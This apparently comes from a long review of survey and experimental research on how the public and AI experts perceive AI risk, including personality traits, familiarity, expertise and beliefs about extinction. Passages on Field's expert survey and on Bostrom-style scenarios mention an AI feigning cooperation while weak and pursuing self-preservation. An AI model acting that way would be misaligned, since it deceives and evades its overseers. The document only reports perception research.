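The AI-specific predictors share between 21% and 40% of their variance with the outcome, while the general ones share about 7% at most. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, but the gap is too large for that difference to matter much. Stein and colleagues' neuroticism scale had high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of 0.90), so poor measurement of personality doesn't explain the gap either.

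### Why general traits predict so little

Part of the gap comes from the questionnaires, which often measure fear and perceived risk with nearly the same question. But fear of AI may also consist partly of beliefs about AI. "I'm afraid that AI will replace workers" is an ordinary way of saying that you expect it to. One of Liang and Lee's questions was how afraid people are of others trusting AI to do work, and a high rating seems to mean only that the respondent thinks such trust is misplaced. A person can think that without feeling frightened. If fear of AI does consist partly of beliefs, its strong correlation with perceived risk partly shows that each person's beliefs about AI are consistent with one another.

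The weak associations with general traits count against the idea that people who worry about AI are mostly people who are anxious in general. They don't refute the affect heuristic, which concerns feelings about AI itself, because those feelings can differ from a person's general level of anxiety.

Even if fear of AI strongly affects judged danger, general anxiety should predict judged danger only weakly. If anxiety correlates at 0.25 with fear of AI, fear of AI correlates at 0.60 with judged danger, and anxiety affects judged danger only through that fear, then anxiety and judged danger would correlate at 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. A study would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Stein and colleagues had 298, and their result for neuroticism is compatible with a link of that size.

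A better test would measure general anxiety, fear of AI, specific beliefs about AI and how dangerous people think it is, all in the same large sample. Researchers could then compare people who agree about how capable AI will become and how well its developers can control it. If the more anxious among them still judged AI more dangerous, temperament would help predict perceived risk even after accounting for those beliefs.

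## Familiarity, knowledge and expertise

Familiarity with AI can mean at least four things: using it every day, feeling knowledgeable about it, being able to answer factual questions about it, or building or studying it for a living. People often have one kind of familiarity without the others. For example, a student may use a chatbot for every essay without knowing how it works. If familiar hazards seem safer, people with any of these kinds of familiarity should see less danger in AI than other people do. The evidence mostly supports this for people who use AI and people who work on it, but not for people who simply know more about it.

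### AI among a thousand hazards

The prediction comes from research that compares many hazards. The largest set of ratings is the Basel Risk Norms, which Hussain, Mata and Wulff collected online for *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024). It covers 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and AI. In total, 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 of the sources were, on a scale from −100 to +100. Another 2,360 people each rated 20 sources on nine seven-point scales much like those from 1978. Each source therefore has about 150 risk ratings and about 47 ratings on each of the other scales.

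One dimension, which combined dread with deadliness, dominated ratings on the nine scales and correlated at 0.82 with average perceived risk. The second dimension explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth. Ratings of how new a risk is, and of how well the people exposed to it know about it, were at least as closely tied to the dread dimension as to the second. The scales therefore did not divide neatly into dread and unknown risk, and it may make little sense to score AI on unknown risk separately from dread.

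Hussain and colleagues analyse the sources together and don't report separate scores for AI in the paper. They finished collecting ratings on 10 October 2022, before the public launch of ChatGPT, so the AI scores would reflect how people saw AI when few had talked to a capable chatbot.

They did find a sign that familiarity matters. They compared the risk ratings with existing data on words, including how common and familiar the words are and how early people learn them. These measures correlated with perceived risk at 0.26 on average, compared with 0.40 for measures of a word's emotional content. Accounting for the nine scales reduced the emotional correlation to about 0.15 but the familiarity correlation only to 0.23. Questions about how new or how well known a risk is evidently don't fully measure familiarity. But these averages leave out whether each correlation was positive or negative,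 so they don't show that familiar hazards seem safer.

These are also comparisons between hazards, not between people.

### Using AI and knowing about it

In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) asked 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 how strongly they supported driverless cars, autonomous surgery, autonomous cyber defence and autonomous weapons. In 2020 they also scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5. People earned points for using AI at home or at work, for saying that they use algorithms when a service suggests films or music, and for correctly answering two factual questions about AI.

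People at the top of this scale were 9% more supportive of driverless cars than people at the bottom, 10% more supportive of surgery and 6% more supportive of cyber defence. Support for weapons was not significantly linked to the score. Horowitz and colleagues then tested each part of the score separately, and the table shows which parts predicted significantly more support.

| Part of the score | Cars | Surgery | Cyber defence | Weapons |
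|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI at home or work | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses algorithms for films or music | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answers factual questions correctly | No | No | No | No |

So support for AI is linked to using it, or to being aware of using it, and not to tested knowledge. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that their factual questions may have been too hard to reveal a real link. They also treat weapons as the exception to the pattern of familiarity increasing support, but people who used AI at home or work were more supportive of autonomous weapons too.

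People can think driverless cars are dangerous and still support them, so concern about safety is a closer measure of perceived risk than support is. Among the 564 people who had never used a ride-hailing app before the pandemic, 15% were unconcerned about the safety of driverless cars, compared with about 26% of the 369 who had, though about three-quarters of these users were still concerned. Horowitz and colleagues argue that people who already let somebody else drive find it easier to let a machine do so. If that is right, the difference comes from familiarity with being a passenger rather than with AI.

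The full title of the study adds that familiarity breeds "both trust and contempt". The contempt refers to people's reluctance to use AI in their own lives, especially for tasks they already do themselves. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for trust. In 2020, people were less willing to ride in a driverless car (2.19 on a four-point scale) than to support driverless cars in general (2.41). But this compares answers to two questions, so it doesn't show whether people with more driving experience are more reluctant. People with a driving licence were slightly less supportive of driverless cars than the 123 people without one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

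Self-rated knowledge of AI was almost unrelated to average concern in the Clearer Thinking data, with a rank correlation of −0.06 (*p* = 0.24). A rank correlation compares how people rank on two measures, so it can detect a steady trend that doesn't follow a straight line. With 403 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to +0.04, which is consistent with a weak link but not a strong one. Travis M. also checked whether concern rises with a little knowledge and falls with more, or the reverse, and found neither pattern. However, only ten participants called themselves experts and only one claimed to know nothing, so people at either extreme could still differ from the rest.

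Self-ratings also mix knowledge with confidence. Someone who has read three alarming articles may feel well informed, and so may someone who uses a chatbot all day. If these two people differ in how much they worry, their answers will partly cancel out in the correlation between self-rated knowledge and perceived risk.

According to *Who's Most Receptive to AI?*, a research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, the people who know least about AI may accept AI products most readily at first, because the technology seems like magic to them. This finding is about products people might buy, and people can be awed by a product and still think it risky.

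### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more positive about AI than other people. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for the Pew Research Center between August and October 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written a paper for or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences.

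| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
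| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Expect fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |

The difference between experts and the public depends on the subject. Experts worry far less about jobs and human connection, but just as much about bias and inaccurate information, which they are well placed to observe in their work. They are, however, almost twice as likely as the public to think AI will reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers. In the German study by Brauner and colleagues, researchers also saw less risk than the public on average, but more in AI that writes the news.

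Experts also disagree with one another in ways that knowledge is unlikely to explain. Among the experts, 63% of men but 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a much wider gap than among the public (22% and 12%). Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

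McClain and colleagues did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the profession. The 56% figure implies that about three-quarters of the experts who answered were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the figure would have been about 50%, which is still nearly three times the figure for the public.

None of these questions was about catastrophe. A University College London survey came closer by asking AI researchers in more than 90 countries to answer, in their own words, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4% of 3,718 responses mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. Other responses mentioned related subjects, such as keeping AI under control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%)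 and humans losing their agency (1.0%). Counting these too would raise the share to about 10% at most.

Karanam presents this result as a corrective to headlines about extinction. It shows that few researchers worry most about extinction, but not that they think it very unlikely. In a 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers gave a probability of at least 5% that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still name misinformation as the greatest worry because it is already happening.

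The wording of each survey probably biased its result. People tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, and a question about extinction makes them think of extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took the perspective of people who expect doom. If other sceptics also declined, the respondents were more worried on average than the full group invited.

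In a newer survey, experts again disagreed about which AI risks were most worrying. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 areas of AI risk, the three whose potential harm between 2025 and 2030 concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each area would have received 12.5%. The question excluded any catastrophe that an expert expected after 2030.

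In the same study, experts rated the severity of risks only within their own fields. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th for severity but eighth among all participants' top concerns. As one explanation, the study suggests that risks outside an expert's field may seem larger because they are more salient. If so, an expert on one AI risk may judge other AI risks much as the public does.

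### Knowing the arguments about catastrophe

Experts who know the arguments for AI catastrophe tend to be more worried about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Participants rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

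One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% knew no more than the name. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated" (*r* = −0.23). Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

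Field concludes that unfamiliarity with safety concepts is "strongly correlated" with lower concern, but the correlation is −0.23, so the two share only about 5% of their variance. The groups are also small. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15% who agreed were about four people.

A handful of safety researchers could have produced most of this correlation. They made up 9% of the sample, probably seven or eight people, and most came from an AI safety research fellowship. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry, which is about 1.5 standard deviations below everyone else. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, and familiarity made no difference within either group, the correlation across the whole sample would still be −0.09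 × 0.91 × 1.5 × 1.5, or −0.18. To rule this out, Field would need to show that academics who know the concepts are more concerned than academics who do not.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of the sample did not know what instrumental convergence means, but 51% agreed that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much the same idea. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. These views are consistent, since people can exaggerate a risk that still deserves attention.

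The survey also included a small experiment in which each person read one of four texts, chosen at random. One was an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why advanced AI could be dangerous, and another, for comparison, was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. If experts doubt the danger mainly because they don't know the arguments, as Field suggests, reading them should raise concern. But people can learn only a little from a short excerpt, and only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

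### Does knowledge calm people?

A common explanation for the gap between experts and the public is that knowledge removes unfounded fears. This idea appears in *Are the robots taking over?* (2024), which lists knowledge of AI among the factors that shape how threatening it seems and proposes ways to reduce that sense of threat. Some fears surely rest on mistakes. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot is secretly conscious and plotting may well relax after learning how it works.

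But if this were the main reason for the gap, people who know more would generally worry less. Tested knowledge did not predict support in the American surveys, self-rated knowledge did not predict concern in the Clearer Thinking data, and Pew's experts were no less worried than the public about bias or inaccurate information. The experts who knew the relevant concepts were more concerned about catastrophe.

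These results make more sense if different kinds of knowledge have different effects. Someone who learns how often chatbots make mistakes has reason to worry more about medical advice from AI and perhaps less about an imminent takeover. Learning about instrumental convergence is a reason to worry about a takeover but not about medical advice. Field's results partly fit this, since the most concerned participants knew the safety terms better but machine learning slightly less well. A general question about knowledge combines these effects, which could be why Travis M. found no link.

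This explanation could fit almost any result, so it is testable only if researchers say in advance which knowledge should affect which worry. For example, they could test people on how often current systems make errors and on the main arguments about loss of control, then ask separately how much they worry about medical mistakes and about extinction. If the explanation is right, knowledge of error rates should predict worry about medical mistakes better than worry about extinction, and knowledge of the arguments should do the opposite.

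### Who chooses to become familiar with AI

People also choose whether to use AI, read about it or work on it, and their opinion of it presumably affects that choice. In *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?*, Schwesig, Brich and colleagues (2023) report two online studies, with 246 and 495 participants, in which people who took a more favourable view of AI's risks and opportunities were more willing to use it. Seeing less danger in AI may therefore lead to familiarity as well as result from it. This would explain why use predicted support in the surveys by Horowitz and colleagues but tested knowledge did not, since liking AI gives people a good reason to use it but doesn't help them answer factual questions about machine learning.

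Self-selection could account for the whole difference between experts and the public on Pew's main question. Pew found that 17% of the public and 56% of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the country. Even if studying AI and working on it never changed anyone's mind, this gap would appear if optimists were about 6.2 times as likely as other people to enter the field: (0.17 × 6.2) ÷ (0.17 × 6.2 + 0.83) = 56%. That ratio is large but not implausible for a career, because few people want to spend decades building something they expect to do harm. The public has also become more concerned since 2021, and many of the experts chose their careers before then. If more of the public were optimistic then, a smaller ratio would have been enough.

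This calculation shows only that the gap could exist even if expertise had no effect. Surveying students before their first AI course and again several years later, including those who drop out, would help separate the effect of expertise from selection. If the students who stay were more optimistic at the start, and their views barely change, selection is the better explanation.

People can also learn about AI because they are already worried about it. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe has a reason to read about instrumental convergence and become a safety researcher, just as someone who is excited about AI has a reason to become an engineer. The average opinion in a survey of "AI experts" therefore depends partly on how many safety researchers and how many engineers the organisers invite.

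## Beliefs about AI catastrophe

Most of the studies so far were about AI in general or about harms such as lost jobs and biased decisions. If beliefs about extinction and takeover follow the same pattern, people who fear, dislike or distrust AI should also think a catastrophe more likely. Few researchers have tested this, and several of them asked how worried people are instead of how likely they think a catastrophe is. The two can differ, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may worry less about it than someone who puts it at 0.1%.

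In the Clearer Thinking data, people who were more concerned about superintelligence also tended to be more concerned about every other AI harm. In the AIMS survey, people who trusted AI companies and AI systems more tended to see less risk. But only one of the four questions in the risk score was about extinction, so the result doesn't show that trust predicts beliefs about extinction in particular.

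### Worry about doom

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, describe a survey of Americans that measured p(doom), their term for agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most of the 402 people surveyed in June 2023 disagreed with these statements. People had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact if they were agreeable, socially confident or keen on technology, and less favourable views if they were neurotic or lonely.

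Someone who agrees with "I worry that AI will take over the world" may think a takeover is likely, find the thought upsetting, or both, so agreement doesn't measure how likely people think a takeover is. Neuroticism is partly a tendency to worry, so neurotic people would probably agree more readily even if they thought a takeover no more likely than anyone else did. Another statement, "I worry that AI is very bad", doesn't mention a catastrophe.

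Stein and colleagues found no significant link between neuroticism and attitudes to AI, but their study could not rule out a weak one. In a sample of 402, a correlation of only 0.10 is statistically significant, so this result and theirs could both be right if neurotic people are very slightly more negative about AI.

Guingrich and Graziano also ran an experiment in which a randomly chosen group talked to ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least ten minutes before answering. OwnYourAI's *P(doom) Versus AI Optimism*, a summary by a company that sells AI services, reports no significant change in attitudes, except that these participants became less interested in talking to another chatbot. The summary looks machine-written and includes a case study that may be invented, so it is weak evidence. A null result would not be surprising, though, because a short chat with a 2023 chatbot gives people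 little information about what future systems could do.

### Fear of a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) asked 159 Americans how much they feared it, how good it made them feel and what consequences they expected from it. They also measured their attitudes to AI in general, on scales such as "bad" to "good" and "dangerous" to "safe". The table shows the correlations.

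| | Positive attitude to AI | Expects good consequences | Expects bad consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a singularity | −0.30 | −0.28 | +0.51 |
| Good feelings about a singularity | +0.57 | +0.62 | −0.56 |

People who feared a singularity tended to like AI less, but the two answers shared only 9% of their variance. On average, participants leaned towards a favourable view of AI (4.79 on a seven-point scale) and towards fear of a singularity (3.38 on a five-point scale). Many people seem to like the AI they know but worry about what it could become, as one would expect if beliefs about future systems depend partly on something other than a general feeling about AI.

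The stronger correlation, between fear and bad consequences, is hard to interpret because the fear score includes beliefs. One of its statements expresses concern that AI will surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable. The consequences were also fairly mild, such as more loneliness, so even this study doesn't show who expects extinction.

Coelho and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which fear and feelings affect the consequences people expect, and those expectations affect attitudes to AI. They chose this order in advance and did not test it against others. The reverse order is just as plausible, since someone who expects a singularity to make people lonely has a reason to feel bad about it. Because the data come from a single survey, both orders could fit them well.

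The model also produced a strange result. Coelho and colleagues expected fear to make attitudes more negative, but the model gives fear a total effect of +0.317 on attitudes, as though frightened people liked AI more. The sign changes because the model compares people who have the same general feelings about a singularity, and fear overlaps heavily with those feelings (their correlation is −0.58). The published correlations imply a much smaller coefficient for this comparison:

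(−0.30 − (−0.58 × 0.57)) ÷ (1 − 0.58²) = +0.05

Fear adds almost nothing once general feelings are held constant. The larger figure probably arises partly because the model corrects for measurement error, which can magnify small differences between overlapping predictors. That figure isn't good evidence that fear improves people's opinion of AI.

### Would an intelligent AI deceive people?

A survey of 325 people came closer to measuring belief in a dangerous future AI. It used scenarios from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI deceives people because it is intelligent enough to see that deception serves its goals. For example, it might cooperate while it is weak and stop once nobody can switch it off. Participants rated how plausible and probable the scenarios were, not how upsetting they found them.

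The researchers compared these answers with the three "dark" traits that Stein and colleagues also studied: Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism. Among participants who said they knew about machine learning, the traits were related to judgments about deceptive AI. Machiavellianism and psychopathy also predicted how much risk people saw in narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks), even after the researchers accounted for neuroticism and the other main personality traits.

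Stein and colleagues found that the same traits did not predict whether people liked AI. Perhaps the traits matter more for what people think an AI would do than for how they feel about it. A manipulative person may find it easier to imagine a manipulative machine. But the link with deceptive AI comes from one subgroup, so it is more likely to be a chance finding. It also doesn't show whether feelings about AI predict beliefs about catastrophe, because these traits are not feelings about AI and an AI could deceive people without causing a catastrophe.

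General attitudes to AI seem to be related to at least one belief about its danger to humanity. In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) surveyed 472 people in Serbia and found that those with more negative attitudes to AI were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. This is almost a matter of answering consistently, since few people would call ChatGPT a danger to humanity and also report a warm view of AI.

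Their results for ideology are less predictable. Men who valued order and authority, or who preferred some groups to dominate others, had more negative views of ChatGPT, while women with the same leanings had more positive views. In a second study, with 112 Germans and 117 Serbians, Jovančević and colleagues found that the predictors differed between the two countries. A link between ideology and fear of AI found in one group may therefore not hold in another.

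### Rating the end of humanity

Brauner and colleagues gave 71 statements to the German public and to AI researchers. One was that AI destroys humanity within ten years. The table compares it with three other statements on the same scale from −100 to +100. Each cell gives the public's average first and the researchers' second.

| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Risk | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
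| destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | +42 / +31 | −43 / −81 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 / −24 | +57 / +44 | −46 / −51 |
| supervises our private life | +56 / +61 | +67 / +65 | −51 / −67 |
| destroys many jobs | +46 / +57 | +49 / +46 | −34 / +3 |

People rated likelihood by choosing a point between "will not happen" and "will happen", so the figures aren't probabilities. A score of −20 means only that they leaned towards "will not happen". The researchers leaned that way far more strongly. The question covered only ten years, so they may still think extinction is possible later.

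The public rated the destruction of humanity only slightly above the average risk of +35 for all 71 statements, and rated more than a dozen others as riskier, including AI that runs companies. If dread made people exaggerate the worst case, it should be at or near the top. The 25-point gap between destroying humanity and surveillance is too large to be due to chance, though the small gap between destroying humanity and destroying jobs could be.

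People thought extinction improbable, but that probably doesn't explain why they gave it only a moderate risk rating. They thought it about equally improbable that AI would make political decisions (−17), yet they rated the risk of that at +63. Low likelihood also can't explain the valence ratings, because people were told to assume that the development comes true. The public still rated the destruction of humanity as less negative than misuse of AI by criminals (−66).

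A more likely explanation is that many people did not seriously imagine the event. Most adults know what it is like to be watched or cheated, and they can picture a criminal using AI, but "AI destroys humanity" may have read like the plot of a film. The researchers gave the statement a valence of −81, much closer to the bottom of the scale than the public's rating, although they considered the event far less likely.

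### Little worry in daily life

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults and weighted the answers to match the population. An earlier YouGov poll had found that 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The word "concerned" is as ambiguous in that poll as in the Clearer Thinking survey, so Rethink Priorities asked separately how worried people were and how likely they thought extinction was.

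Most Americans (72%) said that in their daily lives they worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within the next ten years, but 22% thought so for the next 50 years. When asked to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

Respondents also guessed what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, not far above the actual 9%, so people don't seem to have been hiding a widespread belief in imminent extinction.

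About 28% of people worried at least a fair amount and 22% took extinction within 50 years seriously, but these percentages alone don't show whether the people in the second group were also in the first. Comparing individuals gives better evidence. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry. Belief in extinction predicted worry less strongly, and belief that AI would become more intelligent than people predicted it less strongly still.

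Rethink Priorities suggests that job losses and similar harms provoke more worry than extinction because they are easier to imagine. Another explanation it offers is that a question about good and harm captures people's whole opinion of AI. The worry question may also have favoured everyday harms, because it asked about negative effects on people's lives and on society. Somebody who worried only about extinction might not have thought of it when answering. Asking how often people worry about extinction would have made the comparison fairer.

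The poll shows that greater belief in powerful AI does not always go with greater caution about it. Women were more sceptical than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, yet more of them supported a pause in some kinds of AI research.

### A 5% chance of extinction

Psychologists have studied the same gap for extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 survey that asked 185 Americans how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 20% because a minority gave very high figures. Among 143 people in China, the median was 15%, though the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

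A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives. Yet when another 251 Americans ranked eight goals for society, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower. Fatalism is unlikely to explain the low ranking, since 92% of the 2022 participants thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

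This may be partly because some people do not mind the prospect very much. About a third of the Americans who ranked the goals said extinction within 100 years would be good, or neither good nor bad. Such attitudes may also help explain why the German public rated the destruction of humanity as only moderately negative.

Participants were also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the 2022 American sample and 40% in the Chinese sample. Among the Americans, 71% gave a threshold higher than their own estimate of the probability of extinction. Their priorities were therefore consistent with their stated beliefs, although the threshold seems oddly high for an outcome that would kill everyone.

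Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants began by considering a threat to a city of one million people. This made the scale of human extinction more obvious, and the median required probability fell from 20% to 9.5%. But these participants did not prioritize preventing extinction over five current issues significantly more than the other group did (an average of 0.64 compared with 0.54, on a scale from −3 to +3).

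Coleman and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't base their priorities mainly on such probabilities. The experiment was probably too small to show that. The share of people whose required probability was higher than their own estimate fell from 75% to 63%, so about 12% of participants crossed their own threshold. If each of them had raised their priority rating by a full point, the group average would have risen by 0.12. The actual rise was 0.10, and with 1,000 people a difference of that size can easily arise by chance.

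The second experiment had 568 American participants, some of whom first spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. The lesson did not change their priorities either. Unexpectedly, it lowered the median estimated probability of extinction this century from 12% to 5%. Since a short lesson more than halved the estimate, people's stated probabilities are probably not firm beliefs.

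Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, but their data cast some doubt on this. Participants given no special preparation slightly favoured preventing extinction in the first experiment (+0.54) and slightly favoured the current issues in the second (−0.68). Both experiments recruited Americans from the same website, two months apart, but the order of the questions differed, which may have been enough to change the answers. It would be safer to say that people don't consistently put extinction first than that they firmly put it below healthcare.

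These results concern priorities rather than feelings. A person may dread extinction and still think governments should first help people who are suffering now. The studies also measured views on extinction from all causes, and people may feel differently about nuclear war than about AI.

### Warnings that prompt people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI specifically, in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. The 18 messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages. From each set, they picked the message that would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that would make them least likely to.

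Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, coming fourth. By contrast, Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Many people who express concern when a pollster asks may not feel strongly enough to act.

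The method only compares the messages with each other, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 had moved people strongly. People also had to predict what would make them act, which depends on more than fear. Someone may believe an AI takeover is a greater danger than job losses but think only a petition about jobs would be useful. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI, so they had practical reasons to look for effective messages. The test suits that purpose better than it suits a study of emotion.

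Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the response is weak because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They acknowledge that they took these ideas from other fields and have not tested them for AI.

Their results fit the explanation that existential risk is too abstract better than the explanation that it reminds people of death. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, but messages about them did better than those about existential risk. Children's safety was among the strongest themes, even though focus group participants repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Mentions of death evidently don't put people off when they can picture who might die. Abstractness doesn't explain all the results, however, since messages about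 mental health also did poorly, largely because of one about a chatbot acting as a therapist.

### Does dread inflate the worst case?

People's views on extinction from AI do not fit the argument by Slovic and colleagues that strong emotion makes people neglect probability. If it did, people should rate extinction as extremely risky, worry about it and want to prevent it even if the chance were tiny, because no outcome is worse. But Germans rated it below surveillance, few Americans worried about AI from day to day, and many wanted a probability of about 30% before they would put prevention first, which is a higher threshold than someone who neglected probability would set.

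A defender of the affect heuristic could reply that people overreact only to outcomes that frighten them, and that extinction usually doesn't, because it has never happened and nobody can picture eight billion deaths. The heuristic would then predict that weak feelings lead to low concern, which is what the surveys found. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that a catastrophe's size does not in itself produce dread. One therefore can't assume that people who expect an AI catastrophe do so because the idea is so terrible.

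The reply also risks making the theory untestable. If researchers infer dread from high concern and a lack of dread from low concern, no survey result could count against the theory. To test it, they would have to measure dread separately from the concern it is supposed to explain.

Another possible defence is that averages hide a frightened minority, because most people may feel nothing about extinction while the few who vividly imagine it give it a high probability. The Rethink Priorities data are compatible with this, since people who took extinction seriously worried somewhat more, but the belief may have caused the worry. Some people probably reach this belief through arguments about how future AI systems would behave, as Field's survey of experts suggests, and they could hold it while feeling calm.

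Coleman and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 specialists in extinction risk gave a median estimate of 6%, so the American public's median of 5% is not unusual. Specialists could be wrong too, and those who choose the field may be more worried than most. If the true chance of extinction this century is one in a million, 5% is 50,000 times too high, and a defender might say that dread inflated it. But ordinary difficulty with small numbers could also explain the figure. Many people who think an event very unlikely will type 1% or 5%, not 0.0001%, whether or not it frightens them.

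Researchers could directly test whether dread makes the worst case seem more likely by giving all participants the same argument for why AI might cause extinction, then having half read a dry summary of the outcome and half read a vivid account of one family living through it. Participants would then rate their fear and estimate the probability of extinction. If dread does have this effect, the vivid account should raise both fear and the estimates, and the estimates should rise most among the people it frightens most. If the estimates rose but fear did not, that would suggest a different cause, because vivid details also make an event easier to imagine, and people tend to think easily imagined events are more likely.

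## Experiments and repeated surveys that show judgments changing

Most of the studies so far compare worried people with less worried ones, which doesn't show what would change a particular person's mind. Experiments can show this because researchers randomly assign what each person reads, so the groups differ on average only in that. Repeated surveys show how answers to the same question change over the years, but not why.

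To test the affect heuristic, an experiment would have to change how people feel about AI without changing what they know about it. A frightening article about AI usually also contains reasons to be frightened, so readers who then judge AI more dangerous may be responding to the fear, the reasons or both. Finucane and colleagues had the same difficulty with their texts on nuclear power.

### Messages about skin-cancer screening

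In *Does integral affect influence intentions to use artificial intelligence*, Tong and Sopory (2019) ran the most explicit test of the affect heuristic for AI. They randomly assigned 273 people to messages about autonomous AI that screens for skin cancer. Each message described either the risks or the benefits and called them high, low or uncertain. Participants rated the AI's risks and benefits, their positive and negative feelings toward it, and their intention to use it. The researchers measured integral affect (feelings about the AI) separately from incidental affect (unrelated moods) and statistically controlled for incidental affect.

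People who read that the AI's risks were uncertain felt worse about it than people who read that the risks were low. They also judged it riskier and less beneficial. The affect heuristic predicts that messages about risk will lower benefit ratings in this way. But people could also have inferred that the AI was less reliable, since a system that may make dangerous mistakes may also miss cancers.

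The comparison also doesn't show that uncertainty itself alarms people. The two groups could differ only because the reassuring message gave readers a reason to rate the risk low, which the uncertain message did not. Adding a group that read nothing about risk would show whether the uncertain message raised judged risk or the reassuring one lowered it.

Tong and Sopory then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect on intentions runs through the feelings and judgments that people report. These ratings helped explain intentions for risk messages but not for benefit messages. This is limited evidence about the role of feelings, because Tong and Sopory randomised the messages but not the feelings. If a message changed what people believed about the system's safety, and that belief then changed both their feelings and their intentions, the analysis could still attribute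 the effect to feelings.

The groups were also small, with about 45 people per message. With groups that size, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two messages only if the difference is at least about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily miss moderate effects. That may be why Tong and Sopory found no sign that people's feelings about skin cancer itself altered their response to the messages.

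### Headlines about catastrophe

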